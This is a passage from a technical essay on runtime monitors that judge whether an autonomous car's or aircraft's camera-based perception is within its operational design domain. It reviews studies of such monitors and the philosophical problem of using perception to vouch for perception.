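Choosing instruments is simple once engineers know which conditions make perception fail. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, tried to learn those conditions from simulations. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for steering an aircraft along a runway. Its neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline, and a controller steers by that estimate. The researchers did not know which images Boeing had used to train the network.

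The researchers wanted a monitor that would hand over to manual control before TaxiNet steered the aircraft off course. They limited the monitor to inputs that an aircraft could reliably observe in operation, although their simulator could have supplied anything, including the aircraft's true position. For TaxiNet, they recommend using the weather and the time of day, and suggest that "it might be better to refrain" from using the camera's images or the network's output.

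They built the monitor in four steps:

1. A program generated random situations. The time lay between 6 am and 6 pm, it rained in a third of cases, and the aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline, facing up to 30 degrees to either side.
2. The team ran 500 simulations in the flight simulator X-Plane. The aircraft had to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there.
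3. They labelled each moment by what happened later. They skipped the next five time steps, the prediction horizon, and looked at the ten after that. If the aircraft met the requirement in at least eight of the ten, the moment counted as safe. The horizon leaves time for somebody to take over.
4. A learning algorithm fitted a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the inputs that ends in "alert" or "no alert". The team weighted the errors so that the tree would raise more false alarms and miss fewer dangerous moments.

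The tree had to generalise a great deal, because even a coarse division into 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 levels of rain, 8 starting positions, and the presence or absence of skid marks gives 6,144 combinations, far more than the number of simulations.

Given only the weather, the time and the starting position, the tree raised alerts mainly in clear weather between noon and 6 pm. In most simulations under those conditions, the aircraft did leave the runway, because its shadow caused errors in the network. The tree raised far fewer alerts on very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow. In earlier work, retraining TaxiNet on images from clear afternoons had removed the problem.

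The monitor predicted the failure from only a clock and a weather report, which is impressive because the failure exists only in the images, and the monitor had no access to them. But "clear afternoon" is probably a stand-in for the direction of the sun relative to the aircraft. On a runway that points the other way, the shadow might fall in the camera's view in the morning, when this tree would raise few alerts. The computed sun angle, combined with the aircraft's heading, would be a better attribute than the hour.

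Even with the monitor running, the aircraft left the runway in many simulations near the 1,000-foot markers. Black skid marks covered a long stretch of the white centreline there, and the monitor couldn't infer that from the weather or the time. Torfah and colleagues added information about skid marks over the last ten time steps and trained a new tree, which raised an alert once the aircraft had spent ten steps on the marks. A backup controller, a simple imitation of a human pilot, then steered the aircraft back to the centre, and TaxiNet resumed control after the marks ended. The evidence for both trees is example runs and a description of the alerts, without miss or false-alarm rates, so it's hard to tell how often the trees were right.

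In the simulator, the software can read the skid marks as a value, but on a real runway a sensor would have to detect them. The wing camera could do so, but the researchers advise against using it for this purpose, and the images in which rubber hides the centreline are the ones that mislead TaxiNet. A separate camera pointing straight down would need its own recognition software.

A map may be the best candidate. Rubber builds up where aircraft touch down, which is why the marks lay near the 1,000-foot markers. An airport could survey the rubber, and the aircraft could compare its satellite position with the survey, but the survey would go out of date as landings add rubber and crews remove it. A more cautious ODD could exclude the whole touchdown zone, with or without rubber. TaxiNet then couldn't be used on some clean stretches of runway, but the aircraft could check the boundary with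 only a satellite receiver and a fixed map.

### Defining the ODD by what the system can observe

A year later, Torfah and others made observation part of the definition of an ODD. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, restates their definition. It has three components: the signals that the system can observe, a mapping *obs* from everything that happens during a run to those signals, and a prediction horizon of *d* steps. Let *C* be the set of runs the system can produce and Φ the set of runs that meet the safety requirement. A sequence of readings σ is inside the ODD if:

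*for every run τ in C with obs(τ) = σ, and every continuation τ′ of d steps, τ followed by τ′ is in Φ.*

In other words, every situation that could have produced these readings has to stay safe for the next *d* steps.

This makes the ODD depend on the available instruments, which it doesn't under J3016's definition. Suppose the only readings are "10 am, overcast". A clean runway and a rubber-covered runway both produce these readings, and the aircraft runs off the rubber-covered one. The readings are then outside the ODD, even when the runway is clean. With a skid-mark sensor, the two runways produce different readings, so the clean one can be included in the ODD. The better instrument enlarges the ODD even though TaxiNet itself hasn't improved.

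Under this definition, the readings fully determine membership in the ODD. The difficulty is choosing *C*. If *C* includes a run in which the skid-mark sensor is broken and reports a clean runway, then a "clean" reading no longer guarantees safety, and very little stays inside the ODD. Engineers therefore have to leave some instrument failures out of *C*, but the definition doesn't specify which.

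Nobody can compute this set exactly for a realistic system, so the method learns an approximation. It trains a monitor on simulated runs, looks for runs the monitor misjudges, and retrains it with those included. Cheng and colleagues point out that the requirement used in the simulation can refer to events the component cannot observe. The simulator can therefore record that the aircraft left the runway, while the monitor receives only the permitted signals.

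Cluitmans tried a variant of the method on a simulated car that has to avoid a parked one, in three scenarios of increasing complexity. The monitor didn't receive the cars' absolute positions, which the simulator provides but a real car wouldn't have. When the monitor raised an alarm, the car braked. In simple scenes, collisions were very rare and the alarm rate was stable. In complex ones, the alarm rate became very high relative to the collision rate. Cluitmans attributes this to overfitting and recommends other kinds of classifier. That may well be right, but even a better classifier can't separate two situations that produce identical readings, so a cautious monitor has to raise an alarm in both.

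### Conditions that leave no trace outside the image

Some conditions affect the camera's image but none of the car's other measurements. Temporary road markings are a common example. A crew paints new lines beside the old ones, and both stay visible for weeks. The road operator can report the roadworks, but the report is unlikely to describe every leftover line, and the lines may still be there after it expires.

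Unusual objects are harder still. A sofa that falls off a van isn't on any map until somebody reports it. Radar or laser would usefully detect something solid, but deciding what it is and whether the car can pass is again a perception task. Painted objects have no solid shape of their own to detect. The street art that YOLOv5 labelled as a bus was on a wall that any map would have shown correctly.

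A car might therefore meet every condition in its table, with every instrument working, and still give the detector an image unlike anything in its training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-based landing, calls this mismatch between system and data boundaries a key challenge.

The camera's own condition is perhaps the clearest case of something that has to be checked from the camera's images. On the last of DLR's twelve flights, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate blur. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second over the same airfield, with the camera pointing straight down, so altitude, speed, camera angle and location all had permitted values. The images also had normal brightness and colour saturation. But the share of each image that consisted of sharp edges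 was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, and the team had to analyse the taped camera's images to find this difference.

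## Monitors that judge membership from the same images

The tape over the drone's lens was detectable only in the images, so at least some monitors have to use the same input as the perception module. These monitors test different things, none of which is the same as whether the car is inside its ODD. Some detect a condition, such as fog, snow or a soiled lens. Others measure how far an image is from the training data, or predict whether the perception module's output is wrong.

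### Naming the condition

A condition classifier is usually a network trained on labelled images, much like a pedestrian detector. It outputs a label such as "rain", and ordinary software checks whether the ODD permits that condition. This works only roughly for the invented car's table, because the label doesn't indicate whether more than 2.5 millimetres of rain is falling per hour.

A classifier is also limited by its list of labels. A standard classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its labels, so it has to favour some label even when none fits. Cheng and colleagues showed this by training networks to recognise handwritten digits, then giving them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The networks assigned a probability of at least 0.95 to some digit for about 4,000 of the pictures. A classifier with only the labels "clear", "fog" and "snow" might assign a similarly high probability to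 one of them when the lens is covered in mud.

With vision-language models, which take an image together with written instructions, an engineer can add a condition to the list by describing it, without collecting training images. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), a study led from Volkswagen, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues tested whether such models could serve as "ODD sensors". They chose 232 concepts, partly from the ISO 34503 taxonomy and partly from their development work. These included 96 kinds of scenery, 55 road markings and 12 weather conditions. They collected ten images of each concept and measured recall, the share of images for which the model named the right concept.

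OpenAI's GPT-4o had a recall of 0.40 when given all 232 labels in one list. Splitting the task among five "experts" (separate prompts for signs, markings, scenery, weather, and conditions that could cause trouble, such as hard-to-read signs) raised recall to 0.59. Adding definitions and step-by-step reasoning instructions raised it to 0.73. But asking the model to check its own answers lowered recall to 0.36, and asking it to identify the road type first lowered it to 0.22, probably because an early mistake ruled out the right answer later.

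Using the best prompt, the team compared four models:

| Model | All concepts | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The weather column covers only 120 images, so the top three models differ by about ten images at most. The team also chose the prompt using the same images it used to compare the models, which could have inflated GPT-4o's score. But Gemini did equally well with a prompt that nobody had tuned for it, so this effect is probably small.

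Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is too low for a model to be the only ODD sensor on board. They consider it good enough for tasks such as checking a route in advance, where a person can correct the mistakes. The test was easier than driving in some ways, since the team picked images that showed each concept clearly, mostly in daylight. It also couldn't measure false alarms, because each image had only one label even if it showed several concepts. On a second dataset, with coarser categories and full labels, GPT-4o found 92% of the objects, but 18% of its detections were wrong.

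Much stronger models than these four exist in late 2026. The team left GPT-5 to future work, so the recall of 0.73 is a poor guide to the best available now. Reducing the computation may be harder than improving recall. The best prompt used about 24,000 tokens (word fragments) of text per image and submitted each image five times, while the hypothetical car takes ten images a second. The car could check its conditions less often, but it would then detect changes later.

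*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, comes closer to measuring what a safety engineer needs to know. It uses real recordings from fog, rain and snow to test whether models can judge how well the camera, laser and radar each observe a particular object. The models had limited ability to do this. Many still chose a cautious action, but often without identifying where the danger came from or which paths were safe. Training on bad-weather examples improved the results. One weakness is that other vision-language models wrote the first version of the observability labels, although people checked the finished questions.

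### Measuring distance from the training data

Out-of-distribution detectors need no list of conditions. They compare each new image with the data that engineers used to train the perception module, and reject images that are too different. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested several versions on road images. One of the simplest works like this:

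1. Engineers take a vision foundation model, a network already trained on a large and varied collection of images. It turns each of the perception module's training images into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the content and style of the image.
2. They average these vectors to get a mean vector *m*.
3. While the car is driving, the same network turns each new image into a vector *f*. The monitor calculates the cosine similarity between *f* and *m*, which is *f* · *m* / (|*f*| |*m*|). This equals 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.
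4. If the similarity is above a threshold *t*, the monitor accepts the image. Otherwise it raises an alarm. Engineers set *t* using a few images from inside and outside the training distribution.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, and the training images give (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The mean is (0.9, 0.3), and both training images have a similarity of 0.95 to it. A new image with the vector (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.82, so the monitor rejects it if *t* is 0.9.

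But a single mean can represent varied training images poorly. If half the training images show daytime, at (1, 0), and half show night, at (0, 1), the mean is (0.5, 0.5), and every training image has a similarity to it of only 0.71. An image halfway between the groups, at (0.7, 0.7), has a similarity of 1, although it resembles neither. Keser and colleagues therefore also tested methods that model how the data is distributed, such as fitting several overlapping clusters. They found that foundation-model features combined with such methods beat the existing detectors tested. Discarding the rejected images also improved the results of a separate network that labels the parts of a road scene, so the rejected images tended to be harder to label.

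The detector is meant to detect both covariate and semantic shifts. In a covariate shift, familiar things look different, for example because of fog. In a semantic shift, the scene contains something new, such as an unfamiliar object on the road. A single similarity score can indicate that something is unusual, but not which kind of shift occurred. The foundation model is also a learned component that would need its own ODD, which is why Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their method for computing boundaries.

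### A perfect score on synthetic roads

Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, tested an out-of-distribution detector on Synthia, a set of computer-generated driving videos. They trained a network on 2,392 images of dawn, then added a second output to reconstruct the input image from the network's internal features, on the idea that a network trained only on dawn should reconstruct other scenes badly. The detector separated 1,775 new images of dawn from 13,921 images of other conditions, including fog, rain, night, winter and summer, without error.

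Sämann and Gross measured reconstruction quality in decibels, where a higher number means a smaller error. Most dawn images scored between 18 and 22, and most of the others between 13 and 20. Because the ranges overlap, no threshold could reliably separate single images. When they averaged the score over 50 successive images, the overlap disappeared. At Synthia's five images a second, 50 images take ten seconds, during which the hypothetical car would travel 100 metres.

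Synthia makes this task much easier than the real one because each video keeps the same weather and lighting throughout. All 50 images in an average therefore come from one condition, and averaging smooths out differences between scenes while keeping the difference between conditions. On a real road, dawn can turn to full daylight over an hour, and a shower can begin partway through the ten seconds being averaged. The test also leaves out borderline conditions, such as "almost dawn".

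Other tests create the separation between inside and outside images even more directly. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (2021) made some of its outside images by using software to draw rain or fog over ordinary test images, or to darken them. A detector can then succeed by recognising the added effect, which may not look much like real rain.

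The sample behind the 100% is also small. The 1,775 dawn images make up only about 35 separate stretches of 50. Even if these were independent, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 8% would have about a one in twenty chance of making no errors on all 35.

More worryingly for safety, the reconstruction score didn't predict how well the network performed on a particular image. The network was much less accurate on images taken outside dawn than on those taken at dawn, so the distinction mattered. But among individual images from outside dawn, accuracy fell slightly as reconstruction improved. Sämann and Gross conclude that nobody can infer the network's accuracy from the reconstruction score alone.

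### What inside examples can teach

Well-separated conditions are also easier for a theoretical reason. An out-of-distribution detector typically learns from inside examples and then has to reject outside ones it has never seen. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when this is possible in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* Roughly, they call the task learnable if some algorithm, given enough inside examples, gets as close as we like to the best available detector, whatever the outside is within a stated range.

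"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proved that the task is generally not learnable if the same images can come from either distribution. Suppose grey, blurred images make up 10% of the images inside the ODD and 50% of those outside. If the car spends 1% of its time outside, a blurred image is about 20 times more likely to come from inside, so the detector should accept it. If the car spends half its time outside, the image is five times more likely to come from outside, so the detector should reject it. Examples from inside the ODD reveal only the 10%, so the detector can't learn from them whether to accept or reject the image.

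Even without overlap, Fang and colleagues found cases where the task is not learnable. Their theory supports detection where the outside images differ clearly in both content and style, but they warn against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar limits for a second measure of success, which depends only on whether the detector ranks inside images above outside ones.

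Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a detector can't always learn to tell inside from outside, even if the two don't overlap and it may use as many examples as each case needs. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the outside could lie in those gaps. But the task is learnable if at least a fixed distance separates inside from outside, or if they don't overlap and one of the two distributions is smooth enough that it can't change abruptly between neighbouring images.

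An ODD boundary rarely leaves such a distance. The invented car's limit on the sun's height is 15 degrees, and an image with the sun at 14.9 degrees looks almost the same as one at 15.1. No monitor that relies on the images can reliably separate the two. This does little harm if the pedestrian detector gets worse gradually, since it should then perform almost equally well on both. A condition outside the ODD is more dangerous if it changes the image only slightly but ruins the pedestrian detector's output.

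### Unfamiliar images inside the ODD, familiar ones outside

Pai distinguishes in-distribution inputs from in-ODD inputs, so even a detector that could tell perfectly whether an image came from the training distribution wouldn't establish that the image was within the ODD.

A dataset of runway images gives a real example of familiar images from outside an ODD. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario and colleagues defined an ODD for a camera-based landing system that includes a "landing cone", a range of permitted positions and angles for an approaching aircraft. Only 64% of the dataset's 12,212 training images were inside the cone. The other 36% would have been familiar inputs for a network trained on the full set and for an out-of-distribution detector fitted to the same images. The team removed the images outside the cone before training.

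The opposite happens when a camera develops a fault. An aircraft can be in the middle of the landing cone, in clear daylight, with a visible and properly marked runway, while electronic noise speckles its images. Dario and colleagues' ODD has no condition on camera noise, so the aircraft is inside it, but the images are unlike anything in the training data. An alarm would be useful here, but calling it an ODD exit would be wrong.

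It isn't clear what "out of distribution" means for a single image. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this by brightening a standard set of small test images in steps. A classifier's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Someone has to decide how bright an image must be to count as out of distribution. A monitor that rejects every image from the first step onwards discards four correct answers for every error it prevents at that step. If it accepts the first-step images instead, one in five of the answers it lets through at that step is wrong.

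### Predicting the error itself

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should aim to reject wrong outputs, whether or not the input is familiar. They call an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong. To show how this differs from being out of distribution, they simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using the true labels, and tested it with two classifiers on 27 datasets of out-of-distribution images. Where those images showed new kinds of object, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. Where the images were changed in brightness or blur, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had got right.

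Since nobody can check an output against the truth while the car is driving, an error-predicting monitor has to look for signs of trouble. Cheng and colleagues describe several:

- low confidence in the output, although the digit example shows how misleading high confidence can be
- values inside the network that fall outside the range recorded for the training images
- inconsistency over time, such as an object that disappears from one image to the next

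The consistency check would not help the invented car in glare, because the car's module outputs the same wrong answer, "false", for twenty images in a row.

Engineers can improve the check on internal values slightly, with almost no extra effort, by recording the range only for training images that the model gets right. Guérin and colleagues found that this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with no visible loss of precision.

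*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific test. Researchers identify which internal features the final stage of the network relies on. If an image doesn't activate those features, the system discards the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the confidence score is high. This seems promising because it tests whether the prediction rests on something relevant to the task. But an image could still activate the right features for the wrong reason, for example if it shows a road that looks like a runway.

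*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* combines observed fog, light and rain with estimates of the uncertainty in the model and its data. It feeds these into a network of conditional probabilities, which estimates how reliable the object detector is at that moment and how uncertain that estimate is. If a sensor misses the fog, however, the reliability estimate will be too high.

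### Three monitors for one runway detector

Dario and colleagues compared the main types of monitor on the same task. They trained a small object detector to find the runway in computer-generated images and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 runways that it had never encountered. They required the detector's box to match the true outline closely (the shared area had to be at least 70% of the combined area), and by this standard it failed on 20.2% of the images. They then added three monitors:

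- The ODD monitor reads the aircraft's position and attitude and checks them against the landing cone. It doesn't use the image.
- The out-of-distribution monitor calculates the brightness, saturation, edge content and entropy (roughly, visual complexity) of each image. It rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
- The model-scope monitor reads values from inside the detector and rejects the output if they lie outside the ranges recorded for correct detections.

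The table gives the results as shares of all test images. The last column, an extra calculation, gives the share of images with errors that a monitor would catch if it rejected the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Errors caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
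| Model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together the monitors caught almost half the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do it. The first two monitors did barely better than chance on these images. The detector failed on 17.7% of the images that all three accepted, compared with 20.2% of all images. Only the model-scope monitor clearly picked out errors, and it missed four out of five.

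Dario and colleagues emphasise that the combined gain from different monitors is nearly the sum of their separate gains, which they take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. This evidence is weak, because random rejections would add up in much the same way. The ODD monitor's result is also weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the monitor's job is to enforce the landing cone, and the detector may work about as well outside the cone as inside it.

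The out-of-distribution monitor was much more useful when the team damaged the images with noise, blur, fog or extra brightness. With the strongest noise, the detector failed on 81.6% of images, and the monitor caught every failure by rejecting every image, which is reasonable when most outputs are wrong. The model-scope monitor caught failures in only 4.7% of images. The damage seems to have affected the internal values that monitor relies on.

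The out-of-distribution monitor did worse with fog. The strongest fog raised the detector's failure rate only to 29.3%, but the monitor rejected about 95% of the images, most of which the detector had handled correctly. A medium "frosted" blur almost doubled the failure rate, to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected only 19% of images, the same share as without any blur. Its four measurements evidently didn't detect the blur. The ODD monitor couldn't detect any of the image degradation, because the aircraft's position and attitude stayed the same.

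Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many correct outputs to be used in safety-critical systems. The monitors they tested were deliberately simple, so a stronger out-of-distribution detector, perhaps one with foundation-model features, might do considerably better.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a monitor with a good test score can raise mostly false alarms, because cars should spend little of their time outside the ODD. Suppose the invented car is outside for 1% of the time, and its monitor detects 95% of outside images but also raises an alarm for 5% of inside ones. In 10,000 images:

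| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inside the ODD | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Of the 590 alarms, 95 are true, or about 16%. If the monitor caught all 100 outside images, the share would rise only to 17%. To make half the alarms true, the engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1%.

Researchers often compare detectors by setting each one's threshold so that it accepts 95% of inside images, then counting how many outside images it wrongly accepts. Keser and colleagues also use this measure. A detector with a perfect score still rejects one inside image in twenty. For a car that takes ten images a second, that is a false alarm every two seconds on average.

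Engineers could require several alarms in a row before the car reacts. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur only about once in 8,000 sets of three images. But successive images look alike, so an unusual street that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger many. Averaging over a longer period, like the ten seconds in the Synthia experiment, also delays true alarms.

Ünal and colleagues point out that false alarms are also a hazard, because they can trigger an unnecessary fallback in dense traffic. A manufacturer can make the monitor less sensitive to avoid these fallbacks, but this risks the late or missing alerts that NHTSA found in its Tesla investigation.

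The share of true alarms depends heavily on where and when the car drives. If the car spent 20% of an evening shift outside the ODD, 83% of the same monitor's alarms would be true. Engineers could therefore combine the image monitor with a clock or a weather report, and take an alarm more seriously when the time or weather also suggests that the car is near its limits.

The absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. Of the 9,410 images without an alarm, only 5 come from outside the domain, so an image without one has about a 0.05% chance of being from outside, down from 1%. But this figure is an average over all outside conditions. If those 5 images are the only ones with glare, the monitor misses glare every time, and the absence of an alarm is no evidence that glare is absent.

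## Whether checking membership with the same perception is circular

Engineers could add a second monitor to catch the glare that the first one misses, but the second would also work only in some conditions. This suggests a general objection to using perception to decide when to trust perception:

1. The car can rely on a perception symbol, such as "pedestrian ahead = false", only inside the ODD.
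2. The car learns that it is inside the ODD from another symbol, "inside = true".
3. That symbol is also accurate only in some set of conditions.
4. To rely on it, the car has to assume that current conditions lie in this set, or learn this from a further symbol, to which premise 3 applies again.

Trust in the pedestrian report therefore rests either on an unchecked assumption or on an endless series of monitors, each checking the one before. If the same perception module produces both the pedestrian report and the report that the car is inside its operational design domain, the check is circular, because it is reliable only if the module is already working.

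Christensen and colleagues excluded neural detectors on the strength of premise 3, since using one "would itself require another ODD".

Making the final decision strict doesn't correct errors in perception. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safety layer for agents that run on language models, such as a care robot that visits patients' rooms. The layer estimates the state of the world from sensor data, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the robot is inside its ODD. The verdict follows deterministically from the estimate, so a wrong estimate can produce a wrong verdict.

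But premise 3 is true of every instrument, including thermometers and human eyes, and people can still measure temperatures. The objection shows that every chain of checks ends in an assumption, not that all checks are worthless. Some of these assumptions are much safer than others.

### The driver who checks her fuel gauge

Philosophers have a close parallel in an example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets it out step by step. Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. One day she looks at it and reasons:

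- The gauge reads "full".
- So the tank is full.
- So the gauge's reading matches the contents of the tank.

She does this every day, whatever the gauge reads, and builds a perfect record of matches. She concludes from this record that the gauge is reliable. Her gauge happens to be reliable, but she would have compiled the same record with a broken one.

Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On that view, each of Roxanne's daily beliefs about the tank is justified, and the rest seems to follow by ordinary reasoning. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that other theories have the same trouble, which he called the problem of easy knowledge. In the abstract on PhilArchive, he uses "KR principle" for the requirement that we must know a source is reliable before we can gain knowledge from it. Theories that drop this requirement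 make it too easy to learn that a source is reliable.

Cohen (2010) describes this circularity for perception in general in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*. We seem to need a reason to think perception is reliable before we can trust what we see, but we also seem to need to trust what we see before we can have such a reason. If both are true, nobody can trust perception. Some philosophers reply that we have a reason to trust perception that doesn't come from perception. Others say we may trust it from the start, as long as nothing suggests it is failing.

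A car that relies on its camera until a monitor raises an alarm follows the second policy. Cohen objects that someone who follows this policy could test their colour vision by looking at coloured cards. The first card looks red, so they infer that it is red and that their colour vision got it right. After enough cards, they conclude that their colour vision is reliable, although they have compared it with nothing else.

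A philosopher who doubts perception as a whole has no other source to check it against. The car's engineers doubt only one camera and one network, so they can avoid circularity by checking these against a person beside the road and a tape measure. But they can't send the person along on every journey, so the car still has to establish that current conditions resemble those in the test.

### A check that could come out negative

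People often say that Roxanne should have made an independent check, for example by putting a dipstick in the tank, but Titelbaum complains that they rarely explain what "independent" means. He thinks the problem is that her investigation is "no-lose". She starts with no justification for believing that the gauge is reliable, and she knows in advance that nothing she finds will count against its reliability and that, if it is reliable, she will end up justified in believing so. He argues that no correct theory of justification allows this, except in a few odd cases involving things like memory loss.

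His other example is a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he is a ladies' man and convincing inventions if he isn't. The stories are true, but the king learns nothing from them, because they would have been equally convincing if the jester had invented them.

For a monitor, the corresponding test is whether it could have raised an alarm if perception were failing. Several of the checks described earlier give different results:

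- Shakeri's monitor for "motorway without pedestrians" relies on the detector itself, so a missed pedestrian can't make it come out negative.
- A consistency check stays silent in steady glare, because the detector's wrong answer never changes.
- A monitor that measures sharp edges would have come out negative when DLR's team taped over the drone's lens, although it uses the same camera as the detector.

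A check can therefore be useful even if it uses the same camera. The edge measurement works because the tape that blurs people also removes edges, and the monitor can count edges without recognising anything. Cohen concedes something similar about the cards. If the colours had seemed to keep changing, that would have been a sign of trouble, so their steadiness is some evidence for his colour vision. The evidence is weak, because someone to whom red things always look green would also see steady colours.

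Not all philosophers reject self-checking. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) calls his results on justifying a source's reliability mixed but mostly optimistic. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) argue that a blanket ban on this type of reasoning is unwarranted and that some modest restrictions are enough to block Roxanne's conclusion.

The test is also a matter of degree. Suppose perception is failing 0.2% of the time, and the monitor is silent 95% of the time when perception is working. If the monitor is silent during only 5% of failures, its silence lowers the chance that perception is failing from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 9,500. If it is also silent during 95% of failures, the chance stays at 1 in 500. Like Roxanne's gauge when checked against its own readings, this second monitor provides no evidence that perception is working, even though it sometimes raises an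 alarm.

### Ending at a simple instrument

Engineers can stop the regress by relying on an instrument whose limits are well understood. Suppose a car's ODD excludes temperatures below 3°C, and the manufacturer of its thermometer guarantees accuracy between −40 and +85°C. Premise 3 still applies to the thermometer, so the engineers have to assume that the temperature is within the guaranteed range. That assumption is very safe, because temperatures on city streets almost never fall outside it.

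The chain of checks can stop at the thermometer because its domain is much wider than the one it guards. A learned monitor may not have this advantage. If engineers trained a glare classifier on images from the same drives as the pedestrian detector, a new kind of glare could be unfamiliar to both. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues make the same criticism of advanced safety monitors in general, which predict danger using the very models of the vehicle and its perception whose accuracy is in doubt.

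A simple instrument can also break, but engineers can measure its failure rate in a workshop. The more serious limitation is that it measures an attribute of the ODD, not whether perception is working. A rain sensor can correctly register no rain while spray from a lorry hides a pedestrian. The TaxiNet monitor did predict a perception failure from the time and the weather, but only after simulations had shown the connection. An instrument ends the regress about whether the machine is inside the ODD as written, but the claim that the detector works throughout that ODD still needs separate evidence.

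### Giving the monitor an easier task

Another reply is that the monitor can be simpler than the component it guards, and so easier to get right. Aircraft designers already do this for control. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

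Jackson and colleagues, from MIT, the Toyota Research Institute and a Brazilian university, hoped to do the same for self-driving cars by giving a monitor its own simplified perception. They decided that it wouldn't work, because a monitor should have three properties that conflict when it has to perceive:

- It should be verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
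- It should be tolerant, meaning that it intervenes only when there is real danger.
- It should be sensitive, meaning that it prevents accidents across a wide range of typical conditions.

In snow, laser beams bounce off snowflakes close to the car. A monitor that ignores near reflections until they make up 10% of the total would miss a motorcycle that blocks less than 10% of the view. With a much lower threshold, it would detect the motorcycle but might also brake for snow on an empty road. Software that tells snowflakes from motorcycles would solve this, but it would probably be too complex to verify.

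The same conflict seems likely for a monitor that detects glare. Counting overexposed pixels is simple enough to verify, but a white lorry in sunshine can harmlessly overexpose much of an image, and a small patch of glare can cover a person. A pixel count is still useful because it would easily catch the fully washed-out image that hides the pedestrian in the invented car's crash.

Jackson and colleagues' own solution relies on checking an answer often being much easier than finding it. The main software, which can be arbitrarily complex, has to give the monitor a "certificate" with evidence that its proposed action is safe. To justify driving on, the main software might select laser readings from across the lane ahead. Each reading shows that the beam travelled unobstructed to the point where it was reflected. The monitor checks that these points are far enough away and close enough together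 that no obstacle above a certain size could fit between them. The laser unit signs its readings, so the main software can choose among them but can't fabricate any. In snow, the main software has to filter out reflections from snowflakes, and the monitor doesn't need to detect the snow.

In glare, the invented car's detector outputs "pedestrian ahead = false", so the car continues. Certified control usefully reverses this default by requiring positive evidence that the lane is clear, which a sensor that returns nothing does not provide. The team implemented the idea on a model of an autonomous racing car and formally verified the laser check.

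The laser unit remains in what the team calls the trusted base, the part that has to work for the safety argument to hold. The argument therefore rests on the assumption that laser light travels and reflects as expected. That is easier to examine than an assumption about what a neural network has learned, though mist, glass and very dark surfaces would need attention. This approach is also better for checking whether a lane is clear than whether an object is a pedestrian, because a set of distances contains much less information about what an object is than about whether one is there.

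### Using a different sensor

A car with two kinds of sensor can compare their readings directly. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives the example of a safety monitor that compares a distance measured by laser with one from a stereo camera. This check can come out negative, because if glare ruins the camera's estimate, the laser's should stay the same and the two will disagree.

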